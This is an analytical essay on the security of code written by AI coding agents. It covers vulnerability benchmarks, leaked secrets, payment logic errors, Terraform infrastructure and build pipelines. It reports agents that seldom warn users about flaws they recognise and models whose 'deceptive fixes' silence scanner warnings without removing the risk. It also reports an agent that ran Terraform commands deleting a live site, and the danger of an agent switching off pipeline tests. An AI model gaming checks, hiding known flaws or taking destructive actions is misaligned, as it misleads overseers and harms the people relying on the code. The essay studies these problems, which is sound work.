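*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. The researchers traced each flaw in a set of C and C++ projects to the change that created it, restored the code from just before that change, and asked an agent to make the improvement the developer had been trying to make. The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced code that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of the 105 tasks.

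That figure needs careful interpretation because the agent's code was functionally wrong in 53.3% of tasks. About half of its working solutions were secure. The models date from 2025, and newer ones make fewer functional mistakes, but the Last Secure Code Benchmark reports a similar share for memory safety, with 44% of the working code withstanding the attacks.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, studied one cause directly. They removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project and prepared two versions of the rest. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version but not in the other. The agent had the same task in both.

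GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the vulnerability in 91% of runs when nearby examples were secure and in 42% when they were insecure. All five agents were affected, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the average gap was 35.4 percentage points. The researchers chose places with similar code nearby, so the gap would probably be smaller in an average task.

The gap was also much smaller when the agent could do the job without reading the existing code. In 96 tasks to build a new web service beside unrelated ones, the share of code that both worked and was secure fell by 3.4 points on average when the existing services were insecure, and rose by 4.4 when they were secure. Types of flaw that couldn't occur in the new service had little effect, which suggests that agents copy particular patterns rather than becoming generally careless.

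In the C and C++ tasks, telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap, which is awkward for software teams because they usually want new code to match the old. Telling agents not to copy bugs narrowed the gap, but neither that warning nor a general security reminder removed it.

The researchers then asked three of the agents about code in which the agents had reproduced the vulnerability. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. When asked why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project. Yet they had rarely warned the user in their final messages after the original task. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a warning for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra for none.

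Asking an agent to review its finished code therefore takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. The experiment did not measure how often such a review would raise false alarms, because the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable.

These results also mean that an agent doesn't have a single flaw rate that a company can look up. Letting an agent work on a login system with an unfixed flaw is riskier than letting it work on a clean one, even with the same model and request. Fixing the flaw first protects both the existing code and whatever the agent writes next. Sun and colleagues worry that agents will go on to copy the copied flaws, which is plausible, but their experiments cover only one round of copying.

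### Why missing checks are hard to scan for

A scanner could in principle catch these mistakes before deployment. Scanners work best when a flaw looks the same in every program. In SQL injection, for example, a visitor's text reaches a database query without protection, so a scanner can look for the flaw by tracing the text from where it enters the program to the query. The same tracing rule works for any website written in the same language.

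A scanner can't identify a missing access check from the code alone. Suppose a web page shows the invoice whose number appears in the address. The code confirms that the visitor has logged in, then fetches the invoice. If each invoice belongs to one customer, any logged-in visitor can read other people's invoices by changing the number. The same code is correct if the company shares all invoices among its staff. To distinguish the two cases, a scanner would need the rule for who may see which invoices, and that rule may not be written anywhere.

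The scanner would also have to show that no other part of the program makes the check. That means examining all the code that runs before the invoice appears, whereas a dangerous query can often be found in a few lines.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 web applications and ran two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on the vulnerable code. Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings, but neither scanner found any of the 30 flaws.

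Their own system, ABSENTIA, found 19. It uses a language model and works in three steps:

1. It lists every route in the application, meaning every kind of request that the application accepts, along with the code that handles it.
2. For each route, it works out what should always be true, such as that only an invoice's owner can read it.
3. It looks for the code that enforces this rule and tries to describe a request that would break it.

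The method mattered more than the model. The same model found only three flaws when the researchers asked it to audit each application without the list of routes. It had up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, usually because it ended the audit itself. The applications had a median of 220 routes, so it probably left most of them unread.

ABSENTIA is useful, but it can't prove that code is safe. It missed 11 of the 30 flaws, and for eight of those it had listed the right route but failed to flag the flaw. A separate model confirmed only 51% of its reports, so an engineer would have to sort through many doubtful ones. It also repeated its warnings about two of the 19 flaws it found after developers had fixed them. Login and password-reset flaws are outside its scope, so a clean report wouldn't show whether the password-reset handler from the earlier example is safe. The 30 flaws come from published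 advisories, so the test measures how well tools find such flaws, not how often agents write them.

Noticing a missing check seems to be harder than adding one. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, gave agents a description of each of 46 known access-control flaws, and the best agent repaired 79% of them. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, planted many kinds of flaws in whole codebases without telling agents where they were, and the best agent succeeded in 28% of the tasks. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, so the size of the gap is not meaningful, but its direction fits the other evidence.

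People overlook missing checks too. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. In one, the assistant wrote a page for updating a user's profile that took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The developer noticed at once, but only one other participant found a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. Human approval is therefore much stronger evidence if the reviewer has specifically asked who is allowed to do what.

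### From benchmark scores to a flaw rate

Every task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark comes from code that once had a serious flaw, and Wu and colleagues favored public vulnerabilities with large fixes in large codebases. Most everyday changes don't present a comparable chance to introduce a serious flaw, so the results don't show that three-quarters of AI-written login code is vulnerable.

Security results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working, secure code in 86.7% of runs on its 48 tasks. About 80% of the working code from Guo and colleagues' unaided agents was secure, compared with 27.6% of Claude Fable 5's working code in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. These tests also used different models, but Fable 5 is not a weak one, so most of the gap probably comes from the tasks.

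A model's familiarity with public code can lower its score as well as raise it. Experts who examined failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a public project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. This may happen less with a company's private code, which a model has not seen. Researchers at the National University of Singapore created the benchmark with Alibaba's cloud security group and its Qwen team, and a Qwen model helped write the tests. Qwen's own agent ranked in the middle, which gives no sign of favouritism.

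Human baselines are mostly missing. A person wrote each vulnerable original, so the tasks are ones that people are known to have failed, and a low score can't show that agents are worse than people. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) has the same problem, because its tasks are features that human developers first built insecurely. In a small comparison by Chen and colleagues, a scanner raised new warnings about 4.9% of the agents' solutions, or 2.6% not counting warnings that the human version also triggered. About half of the warnings they checked by hand were false alarms, so this is only weak evidence that the humans did better. In cryptography, an earlier study by Egele and colleagues found at least one misuse in 88% of 11,748 Android apps, so matching human developers would be a low standard for agents.

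A fair comparison would give the same descriptions to engineers who don't know that security is the subject. Until someone does that, the results can show that AI-written code in these areas needs checking, but not that a company would be safer without agents.

Models are also changing quickly. In June 2026, Compagna (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks for the security company Endor Labs and found that 59.8% of its solutions worked and 19.0% were also secure. Endor Labs later got a very different result from the same model with different agent software, so a score reflects the model and the software together. Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken first place on Endor Labs' leaderboard for both working and secure code. Scores from a few months ago may therefore be too low for current models, though the copying experiment shows that newer models still behave in some of the same ways.

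Even a perfect score would not be enough for the highest tiers. In the online shop example, the company could tolerate a serious flaw in one in 2,000 refund changes and one in 20,000 changes to access roles. If an agent passed all 450 tasks, and the tasks were independent and typical of the company's work, the company could be 95% confident only that the true flaw rate was below about 1 in 150. The agent would have to pass about 6,000 tasks without a failure to show that it met the refund limit, and about 60,000 to show that it met the access-role limit. For changes in these tiers, the company needs evidence about the particular change, such as a test that logs in as a support worker and tries to read every customer's records.

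## Code that handles secrets and payments

A payment provider's key fits on one line and a refund function may need only ten, but both belong in a high tier because their authority comes from the account the key gives access to or the money the function can refund. Code that handles secrets tends to fail by revealing them, while payment code often works correctly until events happen in an order that nobody tested.

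### What a key lets its holder do

A secret, such as a database password or an access token, is text that a program presents to prove it may use a service. The service usually can't tell the program from a thief with a copy, so the thief can do everything the secret permits. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers found an Amazon cloud key in code on GitHub in 2016 and used it to reach the private data of 57 million Uber users.

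Demir and colleagues searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services and confirmed that 1,748 keys still worked, including 277 for the payment company Stripe. The 119 working GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 codebases, 4,270 of them private. Some tokens gave access to no codebases and one to 3,496. Another token gave administrator access to a company's infrastructure files and its payment services.

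Two tokens that look alike in the code can grant very different access, so a team has to check what each one permits before rating the code that uses it. The team can legitimately lower the code's tier by replacing a powerful key with one that can only read a single table.

### How code leaks secrets

The simplest leak is a key written into a source file, often because that is the quickest way to make a program run. Version control keeps old copies of every file, so a key deleted in the next change is still in the history.

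Programs also leak keys while they run. A function that logs a failed request may log the key sent with it, and an error page may show that key to a visitor. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a newer leak, in which a program prints a key and an AI agent reads it with the rest of the output.

Browser code is easy to overlook. Before a website goes live, a build tool packs its scripts into files that every visitor downloads. If a script refers to a key by name, a badly configured tool can replace the name with the key itself. Demir and colleagues found 84% of the exposures in JavaScript, the language of browser scripts, and 62% of those were in packed files. A scan of the source code would miss a key that appears only after the build, so a team should scan the built files too.

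### Why a leak outlasts the fix

Correcting the code ends the danger from most flaws, but a leaked key keeps working until somebody revokes it at the service that issued it. Copies may survive in caches and archives, and thieves may have them too.

The exposed keys had been public for an average of 12 months before Demir and colleagues emailed their owners. Within two weeks exposures fell by 50%, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%. Six months later more keys had stopped working, but exposures had risen again, probably because developers had republished some keys by accident.

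GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports even longer delays. Of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. Replacing a key is often awkward because teams have copied it into several codebases and build systems, and any copy they miss will stop working. Reverting the agent's change therefore undoes little of the harm, and a company that can replace its keys quickly has reason to estimate a smaller loss.

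### Leak rates in AI-assisted commits

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, has the largest comparison of AI-assisted and other code. It scanned 1.94 billion public commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets. It classes a commit as AI-assisted if an AI tool's account made it or if the message includes a "Co-Authored-By" line naming an AI tool. If a developer uses an AI tool but leaves out that line, the commit counts as human.

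Over the year, 3.2% of commits co-authored by Anthropic's agent Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, level with the human rate. The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent, since a yearly average of 3.2% can't exceed a monthly peak of 3.1%. The monthly figures are more useful because they show that the gap had closed before any of today's leading models came out.

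GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, although the rate had already peaked by then. Commit size may explain much of the earlier gap, because from April Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) says of GitGuardian's previous count that detecting a secret does not show that the secret worked or that anyone misused it.

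A smaller study, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), suggests the opposite. It compared pull requests from five agents with human ones from December 2024 to July 2025. Text patterns that look like hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 3.3%, but that represents only about eight pull requests, and its typical pull request was more than nine times as long as a human's.

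There is no good evidence that AI assistance in general makes leaks of secrets more common. The leak rate depends on the product, the date and the size of the change. Even a 1% rate would be high for code that holds a payment key.

Private code may be worse than either study suggests. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal codebases it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Agents readily copy insecure code nearby, so they may also copy the habit of putting secrets in code. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends keeping secrets outside the project folder. An agent can still read files that version control is set to ignore.

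### Payment errors that look like ordinary code

Code can keep every key safe and still give money away. Four mistakes are typical:

- **Negative amounts.** A customer orders minus two shirts at $30 each, and the shop owes the customer $60.
- **Repeated requests.** A connection drops, the browser sends the payment again, and the shop charges twice.
- **Races.** An account holds $100 and two withdrawals of $80 arrive together. Each reads the balance before the other changes it, so both succeed and $160 leaves the account.
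- **Prices from the browser.** The page sends the price along with the order, and a customer changes $500 to $5 before it goes.

Programmers call these business-logic errors. *Refunded but Rewarded* (2026) explains that an attacker exploits one by using the system as designed, but in a sequence or combination that breaks the business's rules. As with a missing access check, a scanner can't detect the mistake unless it has been given the rule the code breaks, such as that a customer can't order a negative number of shirts.

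### A refund that pays twice

*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) describes an AI-written refund function that passes every functional test but can still pay twice. Suppose a similar function handles a $50 order in three steps. It checks that the order is marked "paid", adds $50 to the customer's store credit, and marks the order "refunded". When a test requests a refund, the customer gets $50 of credit. If the test then requests a second refund, the function refuses because the order is no longer marked "paid".

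If the server restarts after the second step and an operator reruns the failed job, the result depends on a setting outside the function. By default, Python's SQLite library automatically opens a transaction, which is a group of writes that the database saves together or not at all. In autocommit mode, the database saves each write immediately. Django, a popular framework for building websites, uses autocommit by default.

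| | Before | After the restart | After running it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mode | $0 credit, "paid" | $0 credit, "paid" | $50 credit, "refunded" |
| Autocommit mode | $0 credit, "paid" | $50 credit, "paid" | $100 credit, "refunded" |

A safer version doesn't rely on the setting:

1. Open a transaction explicitly.
2. Change the order to "refunded" only if it is still "paid". If no order changed, stop.
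3. Add the $50 credit.
4. Save both writes together.

If the server restarts before step 4, the database keeps neither write and the job can safely start again. If it restarts after step 4, step 2 stops the second refund. Step 2 also handles two simultaneous requests, because only one can change the order from "paid".

When the refund goes to a bank card, the database can't reverse a payment that the provider has already sent, so the function has to send the provider an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry. Mahmud and colleagues found that some AI-written code repeated the date helper's mistake and built its keys from the clock. Rerunning a job looked safe within the same second but not a second later.

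Researchers tested ten models' 9,100 solutions to 24 everyday programming tasks by crashing the code before each write and running it again. For refunds, none of the working code left half-finished data in the default mode, but 74% did in autocommit mode. The corresponding autocommit failures were hidden in 55% of gift-card code and 39% of money-transfer code. Reviewers could easily miss some of these failures, because one common Python construct looks like a transaction but doesn't open one in autocommit mode.

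Some models needed only a reminder. When the prompt asked for code that was safe to rerun after a crash, the share of working code that repeated its work fell from 18% to 0.3% for four general-purpose models. For six coding models that the researchers ran on their own machines, it fell only from 33% to 29%. Each model gave a single answer without running any tests. An agent that tested its code might do better, but not if it tested only in the default mode.

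### Agents that build payment systems

Larger tests have found similar results. In *Alipay-PIBench*, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2026) had six models add Alipay payments to existing applications or make such payments safer. The safety tasks covered problems such as duplicate payment notifications, wrong amounts and refund limits. The agents' code for these tasks met 97% of the requirements that the researchers checked by using the application from end to end, but only 61% of those that an AI reviewer checked against payment rules. This suggests that a working checkout is weak evidence of a safe one, though the gap is not an error rate, because the two methods covered different requirements and the reviewer could be wrong.

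Those agents had a payment guide written by Alipay, whose parent company ran the study. The guide raised scores in 101 of 108 comparisons, by 10 points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, meeting 91% of requirements overall, but an application that meets that many may still not limit refunds.

The security startup Tenzai tested five coding agents by having them build whole applications. According to SecurityWeek, when the instructions didn't forbid it, four of the five agents built applications that allowed negative orders, and three built applications that allowed negative prices. Holmes and McLaughlin report in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws* that Tenzai found attackers could trick some of the sites into sending them money. Five agents are too few to estimate a rate, but the mistake is basic, and a person who knows shops would rarely think to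 write down a rule against negative orders or prices.

Writing such rules down helps. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, gave five models 50 programming tasks, with and without a 267-word list of requirements. One item required money to be calculated in exact decimals or whole cents, because the usual format for fractions can't store ten cents exactly. Another required an idempotency key for any payment call that a program might retry. When the two versions of a task differed in the number of defects, the one written with the list had fewer 95 times out of 100. Dhuri's main checks covered many of the list's requirements, so they partly measured whether the models followed instructions. But a general security scanner unrelated to the list also found fewer serious problems in the code written with it, 11 compared with 53 in the code written without it.

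Evidence on the other two mistakes is thinner. Mahmud and colleagues reran jobs only one after another, and Dhuri's nine checks cover neither race conditions nor prices sent by the browser. A team should test for both itself, by sending two withdrawals at the same moment and by changing the price in a request. OWASP advises adding tests that the AI did not write for boundary values and simultaneous access.

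### What PCI DSS already requires

Card companies already require businesses that handle card payments, by contract, to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires a business to review its custom software for vulnerabilities before release. If people do the review, the reviewer must be someone other than the author, and management must approve the result. The standard also separates the roles of developing software and running it in production, so that only reviewed changes go live.

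PCI DSS treats payment code as a separate class, but its scope is based on card data and the systems that could affect that data's security, not on the power to move money. A shop that leaves all card handling to a payment provider faces far fewer of the rules, yet its refund function could still issue the same refund twice without exposing any card numbers.

The rule about authors is also harder to apply to an agent. A developer who tells an agent to write a refund function and then approves the result has chosen what the code should do, even though the agent wrote it, and may miss the same problems the agent missed. It is safer to count both as authors and have someone else review the change. A company could apply the same rule to all code that can charge, refund or pay out money, whether or not it handles card data.

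## Cloud infrastructure defined in code

An infrastructure file takes effect as soon as a tool applies it, whereas a refund function does nothing until someone requests a refund. If the file declares a server, the company gets one and starts paying for it. If it declares a role that can read every customer record, the role soon exists, whether or not anybody uses it. These files are still easier to rate than ordinary code, because much of their authority appears in the text in a form software can analyse.

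### From a declaration to a running server

Most programs are lists of steps. An infrastructure file describes a result, such as a database of a certain size, a network that only the shop's servers can join, and a role that can read one folder. Terraform, the most widely used tool for turning these descriptions into real resources, works in four steps:

1. It reads the files to find out what should exist.
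2. It compares them with its state file, a record of the resources it already manages, and checks with the cloud provider how those resources look now.
3. It prints a plan listing what it would create, change or destroy to make the cloud match the files.
4. Once somebody approves the plan, it sends the necessary requests to the cloud provider.

In the last step, Terraform applies every line in the file with credentials that often let it create or delete most of what the company runs, so even a few lines can carry a lot of authority. Changing a 2 to 200 can create 198 servers, and if someone deletes the lines that describe a database, Terraform plans to destroy the database. By contrast, a web shop with 100,000 lines of code may run under an account that can only use its own database.

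*GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intercontinental Exchange, a large American company, manages 75% of its 20,000 servers through such files. The files cut the time to set up a development environment from a day or two to 21 minutes, but an error in a shared file could spread just as quickly.

### A policy with a wildcard

Infrastructure files also define who may do what. This is the core of an access policy for Amazon Web Services (AWS):

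```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

S3 is Amazon's storage service, which keeps files in containers called buckets. The asterisk means "anything", so any person or program with this policy may perform every storage operation on every bucket in the company's account, unless another rule forbids it. They could read customers' invoices, delete backups or open a private bucket to the public. The policy also covers buckets the company hasn't created yet.

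Suppose an agent wrote this policy so that the shop's receipts service could read receipts. The service needs only the action `s3:GetObject`, which reads a file, on the resource `arn:aws:s3:::shop-receipts/*`, which means any file in the receipts bucket. A policy limited to that access would still contain a wildcard, but a reasonable one. The service would work equally well with either policy, so an ordinary functional test wouldn't reveal the difference.

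### Findings in AI-written files

Scanners can search infrastructure files for known bad settings, such as a network port that accepts connections from the whole internet. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) used three scanners to test whether AI-written files contain more of these settings than human-written ones. The benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, has 60 scenarios that involve a single service and 40 that involve larger systems. Shaw tested 12 model configurations (nine models, two of them in more than one reasoning mode) and collected 1,196 files. Shaw ran the same scanners on 634 human-written templates from three public collections.

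The comparison uses density, meaning the number of findings divided by the number of resources a file declares. Human templates with one resource averaged 4.5 findings per resource, while those with 20 or more averaged 1.1. Shaw therefore compared files of similar size. On that basis, every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density. The gap was largest in the smallest files:

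| Resources in the file | AI-written density relative to human |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 times |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 times |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 times |
| 20 or more | 1.4 times (not statistically significant) |

The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, are no longer the newest. Choosing a different model from this group would have made little difference. On the simpler tasks, Claude's extended thinking mode lowered the density by 13%, while an instruction to think step by step had no measurable effect.

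The benchmark's main weakness is that 52 of the 100 prompts were requests for an insecure setup, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote logins. A model that did what the user asked was bound to produce findings. Without those prompts, every configuration was still at 2.4 to 3.9 times the human baseline. But 33 of the remaining prompts were requests for a protective setting, and only 15 described a function without mentioning security. Those 15 would show what models do by default, which remains uncertain because the ratio for this group is 4.0 under Shaw's classification of the prompts and 2.5 under an outside researcher's.

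Following an insecure request is still a problem if the user doesn't know the request is insecure. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) gave two older models 89 prompts designed to elicit flaws. Only 7% of the results were secure, and 75% of GPT-4o's results contained a flaw and no warning about it.

Two other features of GenIaC-SecBench could distort the ratio. The human templates were not written for the same tasks as the AI-written ones, and many were curated examples that may have been deliberately minimal. The software that counted resources missed some in Kubernetes and CloudFormation files, which made up a fifth of the AI-written sample. It found only about one resource per file, so some larger files were probably put in the single-resource group, which would have inflated the 4.9.

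Density also gives every finding equal weight, so a missing log setting counts as much as a database open to the internet. Two of the scanners grade severity, and they rated 18% of their findings in the AI-written files as critical or high. Shaw doesn't give this breakdown for the human templates. The results are a good reason to scan AI-written files, especially short ones that a reviewer might approve without a close look, but they don't show that these files are three times as dangerous.

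### Valid files and cleared warnings

Terraform can check that a file is valid, meaning it is well formed and uses settings that exist. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested whether valid files are also secure. They gave seven models 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks, with three levels of security instructions. The most detailed level named the scanner rules the file had to satisfy. The table shows the four models with the most valid files.

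| Model | Valid files, all prompts | Valid files that passed Trivy, detailed instructions | Valid files that passed Checkov, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 16% | 1% |
| Claude Opus | 80% | 93% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 79% | 2% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 78% | 1% | 0% |

A file's validity is poor evidence that it is secure. When the prompt didn't mention security, the three commercial models each produced more than 100 valid files, but at most five of each model's files passed Trivy and none passed Checkov.

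The Checkov results look worse than they are because a file fails if it breaks even one rule. The most common failures were storage without event notifications and storage without a copy in a second region. Those omissions may matter for monitoring or recovery, but they don't give outsiders access. Trivy's results are more informative here because Vargas and colleagues counted only problems of medium severity or higher.

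Showing a model the scanner's output often helped. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 18% to 61% after one revision. A company might therefore let an agent keep revising a file until the warnings disappear, but an agent can remove a warning without fixing the problem.

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) gave three models a Terraform file and one Checkov warning, and asked for a minimal fix. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, cleared the warning in 80 of 96 files. Only ten of the 96 files were then free of all warnings, partly because the prompt told the model to leave unrelated resources alone.

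Reviewers then examined the 37 repairs for which Terraform could compare plans from before and after. All 23 repairs of planted defects were genuine. Of the 14 repairs to real-world files, ten cleared the warning but left the danger in place. The figure was nine of 14 for GPT-4o and eight of 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one case, a policy allowed every storage operation on every resource. The model added a statement that named specific resources but left the wildcard in a second statement, so the role could do as much as before. Alsaid and colleagues call these repairs "deceptive fixes", but they have no evidence that the models meant to deceive anyone.

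The 71% rate for the main model is unreliable. When the researchers supplied missing supporting files so that Terraform could plan more of the real-world repairs, reviewers found no deceptive fixes among 31 cases. Nine of the original ten cases also concern a single Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a rule against wildcards and Vargas and colleagues describe as a rule about logging network traffic. If Vargas and colleagues are right, a surviving wildcard doesn't show that the model failed to fix the reported problem. The example still shows why a cleared warning is weak evidence, since a team also needs to know what the role can now do.

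### Planned changes

Terraform's plan is a better basis for a tier than the edited lines. Suppose an agent adds one line to the description of the shop's order database to turn on encryption. A reviewer would probably welcome it. But AWS can't encrypt an existing database of this kind in place, so the plan says:

```text
aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
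```

Terraform would delete the order database and create an empty, encrypted one. The company could lose every order unless it had a backup or a setting that blocks deletion.

Terraform can also export the plan as structured data, which a short script can use to propose a tier. The script could put destroying a database in the high tier and changing a descriptive label in the low tier, and send any change to a role or network rule for further analysis. Terraform lists its planned changes before making them, whereas call graphs and language models can only estimate what ordinary code will do.

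Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, measured how often such changes occur. They collected 349,156 infrastructure pull requests from GitHub and used a language model to classify most of them. Agents opened fewer than 100 of these pull requests a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026. The table shows some of the results for agents and the researchers' tentative advice.

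| Type of change | Broadened permissions | Might destroy stored data | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change existing settings | 10% | 8% | Delegate |
| Create new infrastructure | 11% | 3% | Targeted review |
| Extend existing infrastructure | 24% | 6% | Targeted review |
| Move to another platform or tool | 12% | 25% | Targeted review |
| Remove infrastructure | 2% | 28% | Targeted review |

The researchers set their thresholds after seeing the results. Their advice also depends partly on how often project maintainers accepted agents' changes, and acceptance doesn't show that a change was safe. The figures for destroyed data are especially tentative. Even so, the first row shows the problem with delegating a whole type of change. A team that let agents change existing settings on their own would let through the one in ten of those changes that gave somebody more access. Since a tool can check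 each change for new access or deletions, the team has little reason to decide by type of change.

Human review is also less common than a company might assume. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, examined pull requests from June and July 2025 in two datasets of popular projects. Of the merged changes in which agents modified both application code and deployment files, 43% to 56% received no outside review, and the median time to merge was under 31 minutes. The developers who submitted the unreviewed changes may still have read them first.

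Terraform plans have limits. Terraform can't produce a plan if an input is missing, and missing inputs caused 346 of the 413 planning failures in the text-to-Terraform benchmark. Somebody may also change the cloud setup after the review, so a team should save the plan it approved and apply exactly that one. A plan may show that a new server will run a start-up script, but not what the script will do.

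### Automated reasoning about access

A plan shows the new text of an access policy, but the effect can be hard to work out when a role has several overlapping policies, some of which allow operations and some of which forbid them. Automated reasoning can calculate the combined effect. An access policy has no loops and doesn't run other programs, so the limit that Turing proved for programs in general doesn't apply. The analysis has three steps:

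1. Software translates the old policies into a logical formula that is true for every request they allow. A request specifies who is asking, the operation, the resource and any relevant conditions, such as the network address.
2. It translates the new policies in the same way.
3. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for a request that the new policies allow and the old ones don't.

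The solver looks for a request *r* for which new(*r*) is true and old(*r*) is false. If none exists, the change adds no permissions. This is a proof about every possible request, which no set of test cases could provide. If one exists, the solver can return an example, such as the receipts service deleting a backup.

The same method can test a repair. If the old and new policies allow the same requests, the repair has removed no access, whatever the scanner reports. Alsaid and colleagues recommend AWS's IAM Access Analyzer for comparing permissions before and after a repair, but they didn't test it.

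Such a proof can be checked, so it could justify a lower tier, but it covers only permissions, not all of a role's authority. A role that can't read customer records may still be able to reach them indirectly, by editing its own policies or starting a server that runs with greater powers. Like the shop's access-role file, such a role needs the rating of the most sensitive access it could lead to. The analysis must also cover every policy that affects the request, including the bucket's own policy and any company-wide restrictions.

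### Intended and unintended access

As with access checks in ordinary code, neither a plan nor a proof can show whether the company wanted the access. For example, making a storage bucket public is correct if it holds product photos but a serious breach if it holds invoices.

A company can write some of its intentions as rules, such as "no bucket containing customer records may be public." Software can then check every change against those rules, if somebody has labelled the buckets correctly. A person has to decide about access that no rule covers, and experts may not decide consistently. When Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners to rate how relevant the benchmark's scenarios were to security, they agreed barely more often than chance. They were rating scenarios, not approving real changes, but the result is another reason to ask reviewers a precise question such as "Should the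 receipts service be able to delete backups?", which is much easier to answer than "Is this policy secure?"

### A deleted course platform

In an incident reported in March 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live version of his course platform, DataTalks.Club, while using Claude Code to set up a second website. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), the agent ran Terraform commands that deleted the production infrastructure and its backups. Amazon's support team helped restore the data about a day later.

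Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. A missing or outdated state file can cause this sort of confusion. Barrak and colleagues found that about 8% of agents' pull requests introduced a configuration that didn't keep its state file in shared storage, almost the same rate as for humans.

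Grigorev's decisions increased the danger. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he wanted the new site to share the old one's network to save money, and calls this his first mistake. Claude had advised against sharing the setup, according to Tom's Hardware. A forum thread started by dsr12 (2026), *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, quotes him explaining that he didn't go through the plan himself: "I let Claude Code run terraform plan and then terraform apply".

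The agent caused this loss by running a command on the live system. A tier for code changes would not have stopped it, because the command did not need a pull request. The incident is therefore evidence for restricting an agent's credentials. If the agent had instead submitted a change that removed the database from the Terraform configuration, a pipeline could have deleted the database after the merge, using credentials the agent never held. A high tier could have prevented that by requiring someone to read the plan first. In either case, a deletion lock and a backup that neither the agent nor Terraform could delete would have limited the loss, even if nobody read the plan.

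## Build and deployment pipelines, and the files that instruct agents

An agent can also edit the files that define the pipeline for applying merged infrastructure changes. These files need stricter treatment than most code because the pipeline handles every later change. One edit can switch off the tests, scans and approvals that justified giving other changes a low tier.

### What a pipeline file controls

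This is a simplified pipeline for the online shop, written for GitHub Actions, the pipeline service built into GitHub:

```yaml
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - name: Run payment tests
        run: npm test
  deploy:
    needs: test
    environment: production
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
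      - run: ./deploy.sh
```

The pipeline starts whenever new code reaches `main`, the main copy of the shop's code. The `permissions` lines limit the pipeline's automatic access token to reading the codebase. One job runs the tests and another installs the new version on the shop's servers. The line `needs: test` makes the installation wait until the tests pass. The line `environment: production` applies the company's rules for its live site, which might require a named person to approve each deployment.

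Each job runs on a machine called a runner. Along with the code, a runner may receive cloud credentials, keys for publishing software and keys to outside services, depending on the file (Microsoft, 2026).

Suppose an agent deletes `needs: test`, so that the shop deploys every change whether or not it passes the tests. Assume the company merges 200 changes a week, 2% of them contain a serious flaw, and the tests stop half of those. Two flawed changes a week reached customers before the edit, and four do after it. The loss is two extra flaws a week until somebody notices that the site is deploying despite failed tests. A team that considered only the edit's immediate effect would put the loss at zero, because the edit harms nobody directly.

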